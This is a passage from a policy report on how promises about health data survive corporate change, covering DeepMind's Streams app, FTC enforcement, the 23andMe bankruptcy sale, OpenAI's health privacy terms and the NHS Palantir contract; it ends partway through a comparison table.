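The Act's rule on combining data has no end date, and it applies whether the company built a service or bought it. In some ways, though, it is weaker than the Fitbit commitments. Users can consent to combining their data under the Act, often by clicking a button to dismiss a notice, while the Fitbit commitments bar Google from using Europeans' heart rate data for advertising even with their consent. The Act's rule also applies only if at least one of the services is a core service. Google needs consent to join health data to someone's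 search history, but the Act would not stop it from joining data from two services that are not core services.

The Commission first fined a company for breaking this rule in April 2025, when it fined Meta €200 million. Meta had given Facebook and Instagram users a choice between accepting personalised adverts based on combined data and paying for a subscription. The Commission found that this was not a proper choice, because Meta did not offer an equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had committed to offering one from January 2026.

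The Commission has not fined Google for combining data, and the latest fines under the Act concern other rules. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). One of the decisions, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), found that Google ranked its own services, such as flight and hotel search, above those of rivals. By October the Commission was discussing changes to Search and Google Play with the company, according to Stanciuc's *EU says it is in talks with Google over changes* (2026).

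The July decision is still relevant to DeepMind's promise because the Commission addressed it to Alphabet "together with all the legal entities directly or indirectly controlled by" the company. A rule like this applies whether DeepMind or Google Health holds a record, so a reorganisation cannot weaken it. If the Act had covered the UK in 2018, Alphabet would have needed patients' consent to combine their kidney results with their search history. The Act would not have stopped Streams from moving to Google, because a hospital app is not a core platform service and nobody combined its data with data from one.

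### Whether a merger review would have caught the Streams move

Merger control applies when control of a business changes. EU law covers cases where previously independent companies have merged or one has gained control of another, and UK law covers cases where two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct". Google had controlled DeepMind since 2014, so when it took over Streams, the team and the contracts moved within the same group, and no competition regulator had a merger to review.

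The obvious earlier opportunity for a merger condition was Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, which no competition authority appears to have reviewed. The thresholds for review depended mostly on turnover, and DeepMind had hardly any. It held no NHS records until the following year and had made no promise about them, so a regulator would have had to guess that an AI company, then known for teaching software to play video games, would soon run a kidney app.

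The UK's competition authority could probably review such a purchase today. Since January 2025 it has been able to examine some deals in which a very large company buys a small one with links to the UK, even one with almost no revenue. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to tell the European Commission about planned purchases of digital companies and of companies that collect data, but like the UK rule it applies only to purchases.

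Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine changes in the ownership of companies in sensitive sectors, including AI, even when the ultimate owner stays the same. It applies only to deals made since November 2020. Ministers can intervene only to protect national security, so a broken assurance to kidney patients would not be grounds.

Even if a competition regulator had been able to review the Streams move, it would have needed to find a competition problem before imposing a condition. The Commission wrote in its WhatsApp decision that privacy concerns about a growing concentration of data fell under data protection law. Google's promise about Fitbit became binding because the data was valuable for advertising and rivals could not easily get it. DeepMind's contracts already prevented Google from using hospital records for advertising, so a regulator would have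 had little reason to demand a promise about them.

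## Promises to consumers in privacy policies, and what happens when the company is sold

Most companies that hold health data never face a merger review in which a regulator could make their promises binding. Their promises appear in privacy policies, which the companies write themselves and can change. In the United States, these policies have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break them. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe tested how well such promises hold up in a sale. AI companies now invite people to connect their medical records to chatbots, and the companies' privacy promises rest largely on the same law.

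### How the FTC enforces a promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, or that the consumer had a contract with it or lost money. English patients suing over DeepMind's promise would have trouble on all three points. The ban also covers press releases and website slogans. If DeepMind had given its assurance about "Google accounts, products or services" to American patients, the FTC could at least have asked whether a reasonable reader would have expected Google to end up running the app.

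A practice can also be unfair even if the company has made no false statement. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used this rule against companies that collected data under one privacy policy and then applied a later, looser policy to the same data.

An early case concerned Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading course called Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had told customers that it would not sell, rent or lend their details. In 2003 it began renting them to marketers, along with the age range and sex of customers' children, and rewrote its policy to allow this. Under a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed to get customers' consent before sharing anything it had collected under the old policy.

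In 2023 the FTC acted against 1Health.io, a DNA testing company that had expanded its privacy policy to allow it to share customers' data with supermarket chains and supplement makers, without telling people who had already sent in their saliva. 1Health paid $75,000.

The FTC has applied the same reasoning to takeovers. In April 2014, two months after Facebook announced that it was buying WhatsApp, the FTC's head of consumer protection, Jessica Rich, told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its promises after the sale. Users would have to agree before either company used existing data in a way that broke those promises. When WhatsApp began sharing phone numbers with Facebook in 2016, it gave existing users 30 days to opt out, which is weaker than asking them to agree. The FTC never publicly charged either company over the change.

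Consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves, so enforcement depends largely on what the FTC chooses to pursue. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an order from 2012.

### Why HIPAA usually does not cover an app

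The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their bills, and contractors working for any of them. Many Americans assume it protects their health information wherever it goes. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described HIPAA's limited reach in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) and added that each company sets its own rules for health data the law doesn't cover.

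Suppose a hospital in Ohio holds a woman's kidney results. HIPAA generally stops the hospital from selling them without her written permission. If she asks the hospital to send a copy to an app on her phone, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy, but it does not protect the app's identical copy unless the app company is working for the hospital.

OpenAI's health service falls outside HIPAA. The company's help page *Health in ChatGPT* explains that the service is not meant for clinical use and that OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement for it, the contract HIPAA requires between a hospital and a contractor handling its records. OpenAI sells separate products to hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance.

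OpenAI has promised not to sell users' data, and the FTC could treat a broken promise as deceptive. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), an article that the privacy group EPIC reposted, therefore overstated the difference between OpenAI and a hospital when it said that a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser but OpenAI "faces no such federal constraint today". In 2023 GoodRx, a health app that offers discounts on prescriptions, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of telling Facebook and Google about users' medicines and conditions, despite its promises. The FTC could seek a fine for a first offence because it also relied on a rule that makes health apps tell users about unauthorised disclosures.

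The critics have a stronger case about the source of the promise, since no general federal law required OpenAI to make it. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that the company is bound only by "its own disclosures and promises" and can change its terms at any time.

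Some states go further, but even strict American health-privacy laws generally let records pass to a company's buyer. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares health data for anything beyond the service a consumer asked for, and a signed authorisation before it sells the data. Residents can sue over violations. But transferring data to a buyer in a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale, as long as the buyer also complies with the Act. HIPAA has a similar exception for one hospital group buying another.

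### Toysmart and the bankruptcy rule

The American approach to selling data in bankruptcy began with Toysmart, an online toy shop in which Disney held a majority stake. Toysmart had told customers that it would never share their information with a third party. It closed in May 2000 and advertised for sale its customer database, which included the names and birthdays of children. The FTC sued in July.

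Taken literally, "never" ruled out any sale, but the FTC agreed to a settlement that allowed one. Toysmart could sell the data only together with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a related market that adopted its privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' consent before using the old data in a materially different way. Two commissioners dissented. One, Orson Swindle, thought the FTC should make companies keep the promises that had persuaded people to hand over their data.

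State attorneys general objected as well, and the bankruptcy judge would not approve the settlement without an actual buyer. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have Toysmart destroy the list. The customers got what Toysmart had promised them, but probably few bankrupt companies have a company like Disney to pay for it.

Congress wrote a version of the compromise into bankruptcy law in 2005. Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code applies when a company has told people that it will not transfer their personal information to outsiders and that policy is still in force when the bankruptcy begins. The company can then sell the information in only two ways:

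- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The court brings in a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on what the sale would mean for customers, and approves the sale after a hearing. Nobody must have shown that it would break any other law.

Oddly, the rule gives customers less protection if the company made them a weaker promise. If a bankrupt DNA testing company had told customers it would never transfer their data, selling the data triggers the rule and may require an ombudsman. If its policy had said it might transfer the data when selling the business, it can argue that any sale is consistent with the policy. Lawyers who draft privacy policies noticed this long ago, and most policies now contain a sentence allowing a transfer.

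Regulators can still negotiate limits on the sale of customer data. When the electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015, it tried to sell records of about 117 million customers, though it had promised not to. The FTC asked for conditions modelled on those in the Toysmart case. The states then reached a settlement that cut the sale from 170 types of customer data to seven, which arguably helped customers more than binding the buyer to a privacy policy would have.

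### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe sold saliva tests for ancestry and health risks. It had about 15 million customers, and a 2023 breach had exposed nearly seven million of their profiles, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Genetic Promises Under the Microscope* (2025). It filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025 and looked for a buyer.

In one sentence of its privacy policy, the company had told customers that if it went bankrupt or sold its assets, their personal information could be "accessed, sold or transferred", and that the policy would continue to apply to the data under the new owner. But it had assured them much more prominently that they controlled their data and that it would not give the data to insurers or employers. A customer who read only those assurances could reasonably have thought that nobody else would ever own their DNA profile.

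On 31 March the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the acting US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcies. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Privacy Tip 438 FTC Chairman Shares Concerns Over 23andMe Data* (2025), he pointed out that 23andMe had told users directly how it would protect their information, including in a bankruptcy. Cybersecurity Dive quoted him as arguing that, consistent with section 363(b)(1), such promises "must be kept". This was a generous reading, because the section applies to policies against transfer and 23andMe had reserved the right to transfer users' information.

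Ferguson's more useful request was that any buyer expressly agree to follow the existing policies, "including as to any changes it subsequently makes", according to MT Newswires' *FTC Chief Stresses Importance of 23andMe Privacy Protections in Bankruptcy* (2025). Without those words, a buyer could accept the policy and use its amendment clause to change it soon afterwards. However, the letter only stated the agency's position, and the court did not have to follow it.

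#### The ombudsman's report

23andMe first proposed an independent customer data representative instead of an ombudsman, but agreed to an ombudsman at a hearing on 29 April (Guerrini and McGuire, 2025, *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*). The ombudsman was to examine the buyer's security, what customers stood to gain or lose from the sale, and whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's promises.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, served as the privacy ombudsman. According to WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025), he and a colleague met the company, its creditors, regulators, lawyers for victims of the data breach and both remaining bidders. One was Regeneron, a drug company that had agreed in May to pay $256 million. The other was TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit created by Anne Wojcicki, the 23andMe co-founder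 who had resigned as chief executive when the company filed for bankruptcy. TTAM's final bid was $305 million.

Richards filed his 211-page report on 11 June. He wrote that he could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies and statements, and recommended that the company get customers' "separate, affirmative consent" before selling, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025). He thought any buyer should, at a minimum, honour the existing policies.

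His recommendation would have been expensive. TTAM's price works out at about $20 per customer, counting the whole business. Suppose 23andMe had emailed all 15 million people and one in five had agreed. The buyer would have received three million profiles, worth about $60 million at that rate, and the creditors would have lost the rest. Many of the people who didn't reply would simply have ignored the email, but the company couldn't have told them apart from those who objected. The underlying dispute was over whether customers or creditors should bear the consequences when people didn't reply.

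#### The states' objections and the approval

Attorneys general in 27 states argued that the sale of 23andMe could break their states' privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already urged customers to consider deleting their data. In June, the company's interim chief executive told Congress that about 1.9 million people had asked it to delete their data since the bankruptcy.

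The court approved the sale to TTAM on 27 June without requiring customers' consent. It did impose conditions, and the Missouri Attorney General (2025) credited a coalition of states with securing them. TTAM agreed to:

- honour 23andMe's existing privacy policies, including customers' right to delete their data and withdraw from research
- set up a consumer privacy advisory board
- transfer the genetic data in future only to an owner that adopts equivalent privacy protections
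- email customers before the sale closed and offer them two years of free identity-theft monitoring

The third condition is the most valuable because it extends the promise to the next sale. DeepMind could have asked for a similar condition when Streams moved to Google, but its public promise had no such term.

California still objected. Its Genetic Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a customer's express consent to each transfer of genetic data to a third party. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, argued that the sale broke this rule because Californians had no chance to consent or opt out. The wording of the Act seems to support this objection, but the rule protects customers less than it appears to. Before the bankruptcy, Wojcicki had tried to buy all the shares of 23andMe, which was then publicly traded. If she had succeeded, she would have controlled the same DNA data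 as she did after the sale, but the rule would probably not have applied because the data would have stayed with the same company.

The FTC had asked for a buyer that would keep 23andMe's promises, but it may have little power over TTAM if TTAM breaks them, because TTAM is a nonprofit. The FTC Act generally covers only organisations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The conditions of the sale and state laws therefore matter more than they would if the buyer were a for-profit company.

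TTAM completed the purchase on 14 July 2025 and now operates as the 23andMe Research Institute. The sale worked out fairly well for customers, partly because of who the buyer was. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, suggest that customers may feel relieved that the data did not end up under different leadership, but warn that companies will sell genetic data again and that existing law does not fully protect it. The Don't Sell My DNA Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personal information, which Congress wrote with names, addresses and card numbers in mind, and would require customers' consent to a sale.

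### What OpenAI has promised about health records

OpenAI announced a health service in January 2026 and relaunched it in a different form in July. Its promises changed each time, and by November its terms were looser than what it had announced in July.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and fitness apps. Information could pass from ordinary chats into the health space, but health information would "never flow back". OpenAI said it would not use conversations in the space to train its models. It first offered the feature to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

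OpenAI ended the separate space that summer, after finding that more than 70% of the health conversations of people with access took place outside it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July, announced that American users could let ChatGPT draw on their records in any conversation. This is useful, since someone asking for a restaurant may want ChatGPT to remember an allergy. OpenAI kept the promise about training and made it more explicit. It would not use connected records, or conversations that drew on them, to train its models or target adverts, "regardless of the model-training setting" the user had chosen.

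OpenAI's current *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) for the service, updated on 19 November, contains a narrower promise. The company still does not train on the records themselves, but depending on the user's settings, it may now use conversations that refer to them, and content derived from them, to improve its models.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also covers the service, and its May version has the clauses on affiliates and corporate deals. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, a September revision mostly concerned advertising data and references to the company's Sora and Atlas products.

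| | What OpenAI announced | What its terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from other data | January: health information never flows into other chats. July: ChatGPT can use it in any chat, and asks first by default | ChatGPT can use it in any chat, and the default setting allows "low-risk actions" |
| Training | No training on connected records or on chats that use them, whatever the user's settings | No training on the records; OpenAI may train on chats that refer to them unless the user turns this off |
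| Advertising | July: no targeting based on the records or on chats that use them | No targeting based on the records; no matching promise about chats |
| Affiliates | No promise | OpenAI may share personal data with companies under common control, which may use it in line with the policy |
| Merger, sale or bankruptcy | No promise | OpenAI may show the data to possible buyers and transfer it to a successor or affiliate |
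| Right to amend | No promise | OpenAI may change the notice, and "may" give extra warning of material changes |

The announcements go beyond the terms on training, advertising and permission, most clearly on training. Suppose a man connects his records in August and asks ChatGPT to explain his latest kidney result. ChatGPT quotes the figure, compares it with last year's and lists possible causes. OpenAI's August announcement promised not to train on either the record or the conversation. Under the November notice, OpenAI would still not train on the record, but it could train on the conversation. Excluding "data synced" but not "conversations that reference" it gives little protection when the conversation contains the data. DeepMind's phrase "patient data" had a similar gap.

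Users can, however, turn training off with one setting, and OpenAI wrote in January that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. OpenAI also kept its older promise to people who had used the first version of the service. Their earlier chats and files remain in a separate project with the old controls, and memories from that project cannot carry over to other chats.

OpenAI's November notice does not specify whether the new rule applies to conversations from between July and the change. If it does, and OpenAI did not first get users' agreement, the change would closely resemble Gateway Learning's. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to train on users' data could be unfair or deceptive. The FTC would have much less to object to if OpenAI applies the rule only to newer conversations and has told users about it. The July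 announcement carries no note of the change, so a person who reads it today will be misled.

The advertising gap may be a drafting accident, and OpenAI has given no sign that it uses conversations about medical records to choose adverts. But the gap matters more than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and now personalises them for users of its free and cheapest plans, subject to their settings. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the company had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

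A company can also use its privacy policy as a defence. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a user's privacy lawsuit, arguing that she had consented to its terms and policy, which told users that it might disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). OpenAI writes the policy, which contains both its promises to users and the permissions it can cite in its defence.

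### How the main rivals compare

Google trains on conversations with its health coach only if the user opts in, whereas OpenAI users have to find a setting and turn it off to keep their conversations out of training. In Europe, the Fitbit commitments also restrict what Google can do with data from its wearables.

Google's general privacy policy has for years included two commitments that are missing from OpenAI's terms. Google promises not to reduce users' rights under the policy without their explicit consent, and to give notice before a merger or sale puts their data under a different policy. These are only the company's own promises, but the FTC could enforce them, and they directly address corporate change.

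Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, the same month as OpenAI's first version, and aimed it at consumers as well as hospitals. AIChief's *Warning* says Anthropic marketed it as "HIPAA-ready". That label is of very little use to consumers, because although HIPAA can apply when a hospital uses the product under the right contract, a person who connects their own records at home is in much the same legal position as a ChatGPT user.

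### If OpenAI changed hands

OpenAI defines an affiliate as any company that controls it, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A company that bought OpenAI would therefore become an affiliate on the day of the purchase, and OpenAI could share personal data with it under the existing policy without breaking a promise or asking for consent. The buyer could use the data only in a manner consistent with the policy, but it would also control OpenAI, which can amend the policy.

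The clause on corporate deals in OpenAI's May policy is also broad. It covers reorganisation, bankruptcy and the "transition of service to another provider", which fairly describes what happened to Streams in 2019. It does not say that the policy will still apply to customers' data after a sale. 23andMe had told its customers this, and both the FTC and the ombudsman drew on that promise. Because OpenAI allows transfers, a bankruptcy court might also conclude that section 363(b)(1) did not require an ombudsman.

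Users could still protect themselves by deleting their data, as 1.9 million 23andMe customers chose to do. OpenAI promises to delete synced records within 30 days after a user disconnects the account they came from. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation too.

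## Contract terms and technical limits that can outlast a change of owner

A hospital can negotiate the terms on which it shares patient records, whereas someone who connects their medical records to ChatGPT has to accept OpenAI's terms. The Royal Free's November 2016 contracts limited what DeepMind could do with patient records but did much less to control which company held them. Hospitals have several tools that could have strengthened that control, although most work only if the hospital is willing to use them.

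### Limits on which companies can see the data

The most direct tool is a clause that bars the supplier's affiliates from accessing the records. It works best as a list of the companies that may handle them, because a list containing only DeepMind excludes every other Alphabet company, including any created later. A ban on "Google" could lead to disputes about which companies it covers. The clause should also bar storage on an affiliate's servers and access by an affiliate's staff, because otherwise a Google engineer with a DeepMind login could read the records.

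The hospital can still agree to change the list. The list also offers little protection if someone buys the listed company, because the company can keep its name under new control.

A change-of-control clause lets a hospital end a contract if the supplier's owner changes. An ordinary one would not have helped when Streams moved to Google, because Alphabet owned DeepMind before and after the move.

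A no-novation clause mostly repeats the general law on a supplier's duties, but it can also stop the supplier from transferring its rights, which a company can often do without the other party's consent. The clause does not stop the supplier's staff from leaving, as the hospitals that used Streams discovered. A better clause would also require the hospital's consent before the supplier moved the team or the software.

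### Giving someone besides the hospital a way to enforce the terms

The Royal Free and DeepMind could have given patients a right to enforce the contract by adding a sentence under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. Few companies would agree to let 1.6 million people sue them, so a more realistic clause would name one organisation, such as a patients' charity, and require its consent to any change in the list of permitted companies. The Act allows this kind of clause, which would stop the hospital and the company from changing the list on their own. They could still wait for the contract to expire and sign a new one without the clause.

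A charity or hospital would have trouble proving that a breach of contract had cost it anything. A contract can avoid this problem by fixing the damages in advance. English courts enforce fixed damages if they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, who had overstayed in a free car park, even though the company that ran it had lost nothing.

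If a contract set damages of £10 for each record that reached an affiliate, the damages for 1.6 million records would be £16 million, or about half an hour of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. A larger sum would deter Alphabet more, but a court might find it excessive, and an insolvent company might pay nothing.

A hospital can't enforce these terms without knowing what the company is doing, so it also needs audit rights. These should cover affiliates' systems, since an inspection of DeepMind's servers would not reveal a copy on Google's. Tamper-evident logs would make inspections easier, and a hospital without the staff to carry them out could insist on an independent monitoring trustee, like the one appointed for Google's purchase of Fitbit. The audit rights should last for a year or two after the contract ends, when the company is supposed to be deleting the data.

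### Deletion with proof

Most contracts with data processors require them to delete or return the data when the contract ends. A stronger clause requires a director to sign a certificate listing every system that held the records, including backups and subcontractors' copies, and the date the company erased the records from each. It should also cover extracts, test files and any software trained on the records.

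A deletion certificate cannot prove that no copy remains, but a director who knowingly signs a false one risks a fraud claim, and the hospital can compare the certificate's list with the access logs. The main weakness is timing, because new contracts can keep postponing the deletion date, as they did at the Royal Free.

### Encryption keys held by the hospital

Encryption can give a hospital some control that does not depend on the company's cooperation. A typical system works like this:

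1. The supplier encrypts each batch of records with its own "data key".
2. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the hospital's hardware, and stores only the encrypted data key beside the records.
3. When a doctor opens a record, the supplier's system sends the encrypted data key to the hospital. The hospital's hardware unlocks it, sends it back and logs the request.
4. The supplier's system decrypts the record, shows it to the doctor and discards the unlocked key.

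If the hospital disables the master key, nobody can read the stored records or their backups. This protects the records even from a new owner or liquidator who has never heard of the promise. The large cloud companies already sell versions of this arrangement.

Encryption is weakest while the app is running, because the supplier's computers then handle readable records, and a dishonest supplier could keep copies of them or of the unlocked data keys. A kidney alert has to read every new blood result, so the system would use the keys all day. A newer technique, confidential computing, reduces this risk by running the program in a sealed part of the processor. The hospital releases the key only if the processor can prove that it is running the approved program. However, researchers have found ways into several of these sealed areas, and the hospital has to approve every update.

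Disabling the key would also switch off the app, and a hospital would hesitate to do that without a replacement.

### Running the software where the data already is

A secure data environment is a computer system, run by or for the health service, where approved people can analyse records without taking them away. Since 2022 the government's policy has been to make these the default way for outside organisations to use NHS data for research and planning.

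OpenSAFELY, which researchers in Oxford and London built with two GP software companies in 2020, strictly limits access to patient records. Researchers write their programs using made-up data. The platform then runs the programs on real GP records that the researchers never see, and staff check the results before releasing them. If a researcher's employer changes owners, the new owner gets the released tables of results and a login that the platform can close.

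A hospital can apply the same idea to patient care by running the supplier's software on its own servers. Streams consisted of a decision tree and a record viewer, neither of which needs a large technology company's computers.

This approach has weaknesses too. The supplier still writes the software updates, and an update could send records out unless the hospital blocks the connection. If the supplier trains AI inside the environment, the finished model may retain some information from the records when it leaves. The health service may also hire a company to run the environment, in which case that company's ownership matters too. Hospitals are not always good at security either. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts.

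### Directors, special shares and trusts

DeepMind could have written the promise into its articles of association, the company's internal rulebook, but Google could have removed it at any time. Shareholders can normally change the articles with a 75% vote. The Companies Act 2006 lets a company make an article harder to change, but the shareholders can still change it if they all agree. A wholly owned subsidiary has only one shareholder, its parent, so the parent's agreement is enough.

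Independent directors have the same problem, because shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority. Government backing doesn't always help either. When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* in 1981, he promised ministers that independent directors would have to approve the hiring and firing of editors. The editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure from Murdoch a year later, and in 2022 ministers released the company from the promise.

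A special share can carry a right to veto particular decisions. It is stronger if someone outside the corporate group holds it, because the parent then cannot remove that right without the holder's consent. The news agency Reuters created one in 1984 to protect its independence and gave it to a separate company run by trustees. The share survived when Thomson, a Canadian publisher, bought Reuters in 2008. But Reuters had a rule that nobody could own more than 15% of it, and the trustees waived that rule so that the Thomson family could take control.

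A hospital could also consider a trust, in which trustees look after something for other people's benefit. English courts have generally refused to treat information as property, so the records themselves are hard to put in a trust. But trustees could hold a special share or an encryption key, and the company could not dismiss them.

A special share that only gives a veto over changes to a company's constitution does not stop the parent from moving the company's staff, software and contracts to another subsidiary, which is roughly what happened to Streams. The veto would have to cover those transfers as well. Google is unlikely to have granted such a veto, since it refused DeepMind's request for legal independence.

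### The Palantir contract

The largest current test of these tools is the NHS Federated Data Platform, software that connects records held in different hospital systems so that staff can, for example, schedule operations. In November 2023, NHS England chose a group led by Palantir, an American data analytics company, to supply it. Each participating hospital trust has its own version and is the controller of the data in it, while NHS England runs a national version, according to Powell's 2026 House of Commons Library briefing, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*

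The terms are public, but the NHS was slow to publish them. According to HSJ, a health service magazine, the first version blacked out the entire section on personal data apart from its title. A fuller version appeared four months after the award. NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) contains many of the tools that the Royal Free lacked:

| Subject | What the contract provides | Weak point |
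|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Palantir may use NHS data only to provide the service, and may not base any product on it or on "learning or insight" from it | Palantir can collect data on how staff use the platform |
| Access | Only staff who need the data; no attempts to identify patients; no transfers abroad without written consent | No ban that names other Palantir companies |
| Subcontracting | Written consent for each subcontractor, and for each company that processes personal data | NHS England cannot unreasonably refuse a subcontractor |
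| Audit | The NHS or its auditor can inspect how Palantir processes data | The NHS has to use the right |
| Change of control | Palantir must report it within a month, and NHS England can terminate | The right lapses if NHS England does not object within six months |
| Novation | Not without NHS England's written consent | NHS England can consent |
| Third parties | Some rights for NHS organisations | They need NHS England's permission to enforce them, and patients have none |
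| Fixed damages | Set payments for delays and poor performance | No set payment for misusing data in the main clauses, and the liability limits are redacted |
| Deletion | Palantir must delete or return personal data at the end if the NHS instructs it to in writing | No certificate required in the deletion clauses |
| Insolvency | NHS England can terminate, and Palantir must warn it of financial trouble | A warning does not provide a replacement |

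DeepMind's pledge referred to "patient data", which left a gap for software trained on that data. The purpose clause in Palantir's NHS contract closes this gap. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives training an AI model on NHS data as an example of what Palantir cannot do, and the contract's wording supports this.

Palantir's platform terms define the exception for data on how staff use the platform. Palantir can change those terms on three months' notice without NHS England's consent, as long as the changes do not shift much risk or liability. NHS England has six weeks to object and can terminate if the two sides cannot agree. If it does nothing, the new terms apply. The exception does not cover patient records, but a supplier that can change a definition can easily reinterpret a promise that relies on it.

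The contract also protects against one kind of corporate change. Under a separate contract, another supplier provides NHS England with the platform's privacy technology, which helps to hide patients' identities from Palantir. If Palantir gains control of that supplier, NHS England can terminate its contract with Palantir.

Another clause in NHS England's contract with Palantir would have mattered in the DeepMind case. Under it, the contract replaces all earlier promises between the parties, and both sides agree that they did not rely on any others. NHS England therefore cannot enforce a supplier's assurance in a newspaper under the contract. Palantir does guarantee that its written statements in the bidding process were true, except where the contract has replaced them. A hospital that wants a promise about affiliates should get it in the bid or, better, in the contract.

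The customer can change as well as the supplier. In March 2025 the government announced it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. The contract allows NHS England to transfer its rights to a successor without Palantir's consent. Patients who were comfortable with NHS England running the national platform may feel differently about a government department, but they have no say in the transfer either.

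#### Criticisms and replies

Powell lists the main concerns as the fairness of the procurement, Palantir's values, the difficulty of switching supplier, compatibility with local systems, evidence of benefits and public trust. NHS England and Palantir reply that the competition was fair, that the contract guards against lock-in and that the platform is improving care.

NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* bars Palantir from damaging public trust in the NHS through anything it does "in relation to this Agreement", which leaves out its other work and its founders' opinions. The rule for subcontractors is stricter, because NHS England can have one removed for embarrassing the NHS even if the conduct had nothing to do with the platform. The accounting firm PwC, one of four subcontractors named in the schedules, could therefore lose its role over an unrelated scandal, but Palantir could not.

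NHS England points out that hospitals can export their data at any time, that its own staff build many of the products, and that it committed to only three years at first. These are useful protections against lock-in, but Palantir owns Foundry, the underlying software, so a new supplier would probably have to rebuild much of what the NHS has built on it. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers.

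#### The break point

The contract began in March 2024, and its first term runs until March 2027. NHS England can then extend it by two years, then by one year twice, to March 2031. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to leave the contract at the first opportunity and find a British or in-house replacement (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The Health and Social Care Committee later also called for an alternative. Its chair, Layla Moran, said the government's arguments for keeping the platform had unravelled "little by little" (Morning Star, *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*).

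Under the published clause, NHS England's contract with Palantir ends automatically unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants more time, so ministers could have ended it by doing nothing. NHS England's chief data officer told MPs the opposite, that NHS England would have to inform Palantir by December 2026 if it was not extending. NHS England can also terminate at any time without giving a reason, but it would then owe its unpaid bills and some of Palantir's losses on fixed-price extra work, under a formula that is blacked out in the published version.

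On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract to 2029, calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a new contract will begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, and that Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir called the decision good news for patients. The campaign group Foxglove complained that ministers could have ended the contract and were "continuing it for two more years" (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

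The timetable looks tight. If the two-year extension ends in March 2029, the search has to start by September 2027 to finish in time, and even that leaves no time to move hospitals to a new system. *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (Digital Health, 2026) describes the outside evaluation as a three-year project from March 2026, so its final report will come in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice. NHS England will still have the option of two more years, so the 2029 end date rests on a minister's public statement, and a later minister could change it without breaking the contract.

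### How each tool copes with corporate change

The scores below are judgements that assume good drafting and a hospital that uses its rights. "Strong" means the tool can usually prevent or reverse the harm to the promise, "some" means it helps but leaves an obvious gap, and "none" means it makes almost no difference.

| Tool | Reinterpretation of the promise | New management | Reorganisation within a group | Sale | Insolvency |
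|---|---|---|---|---|---|
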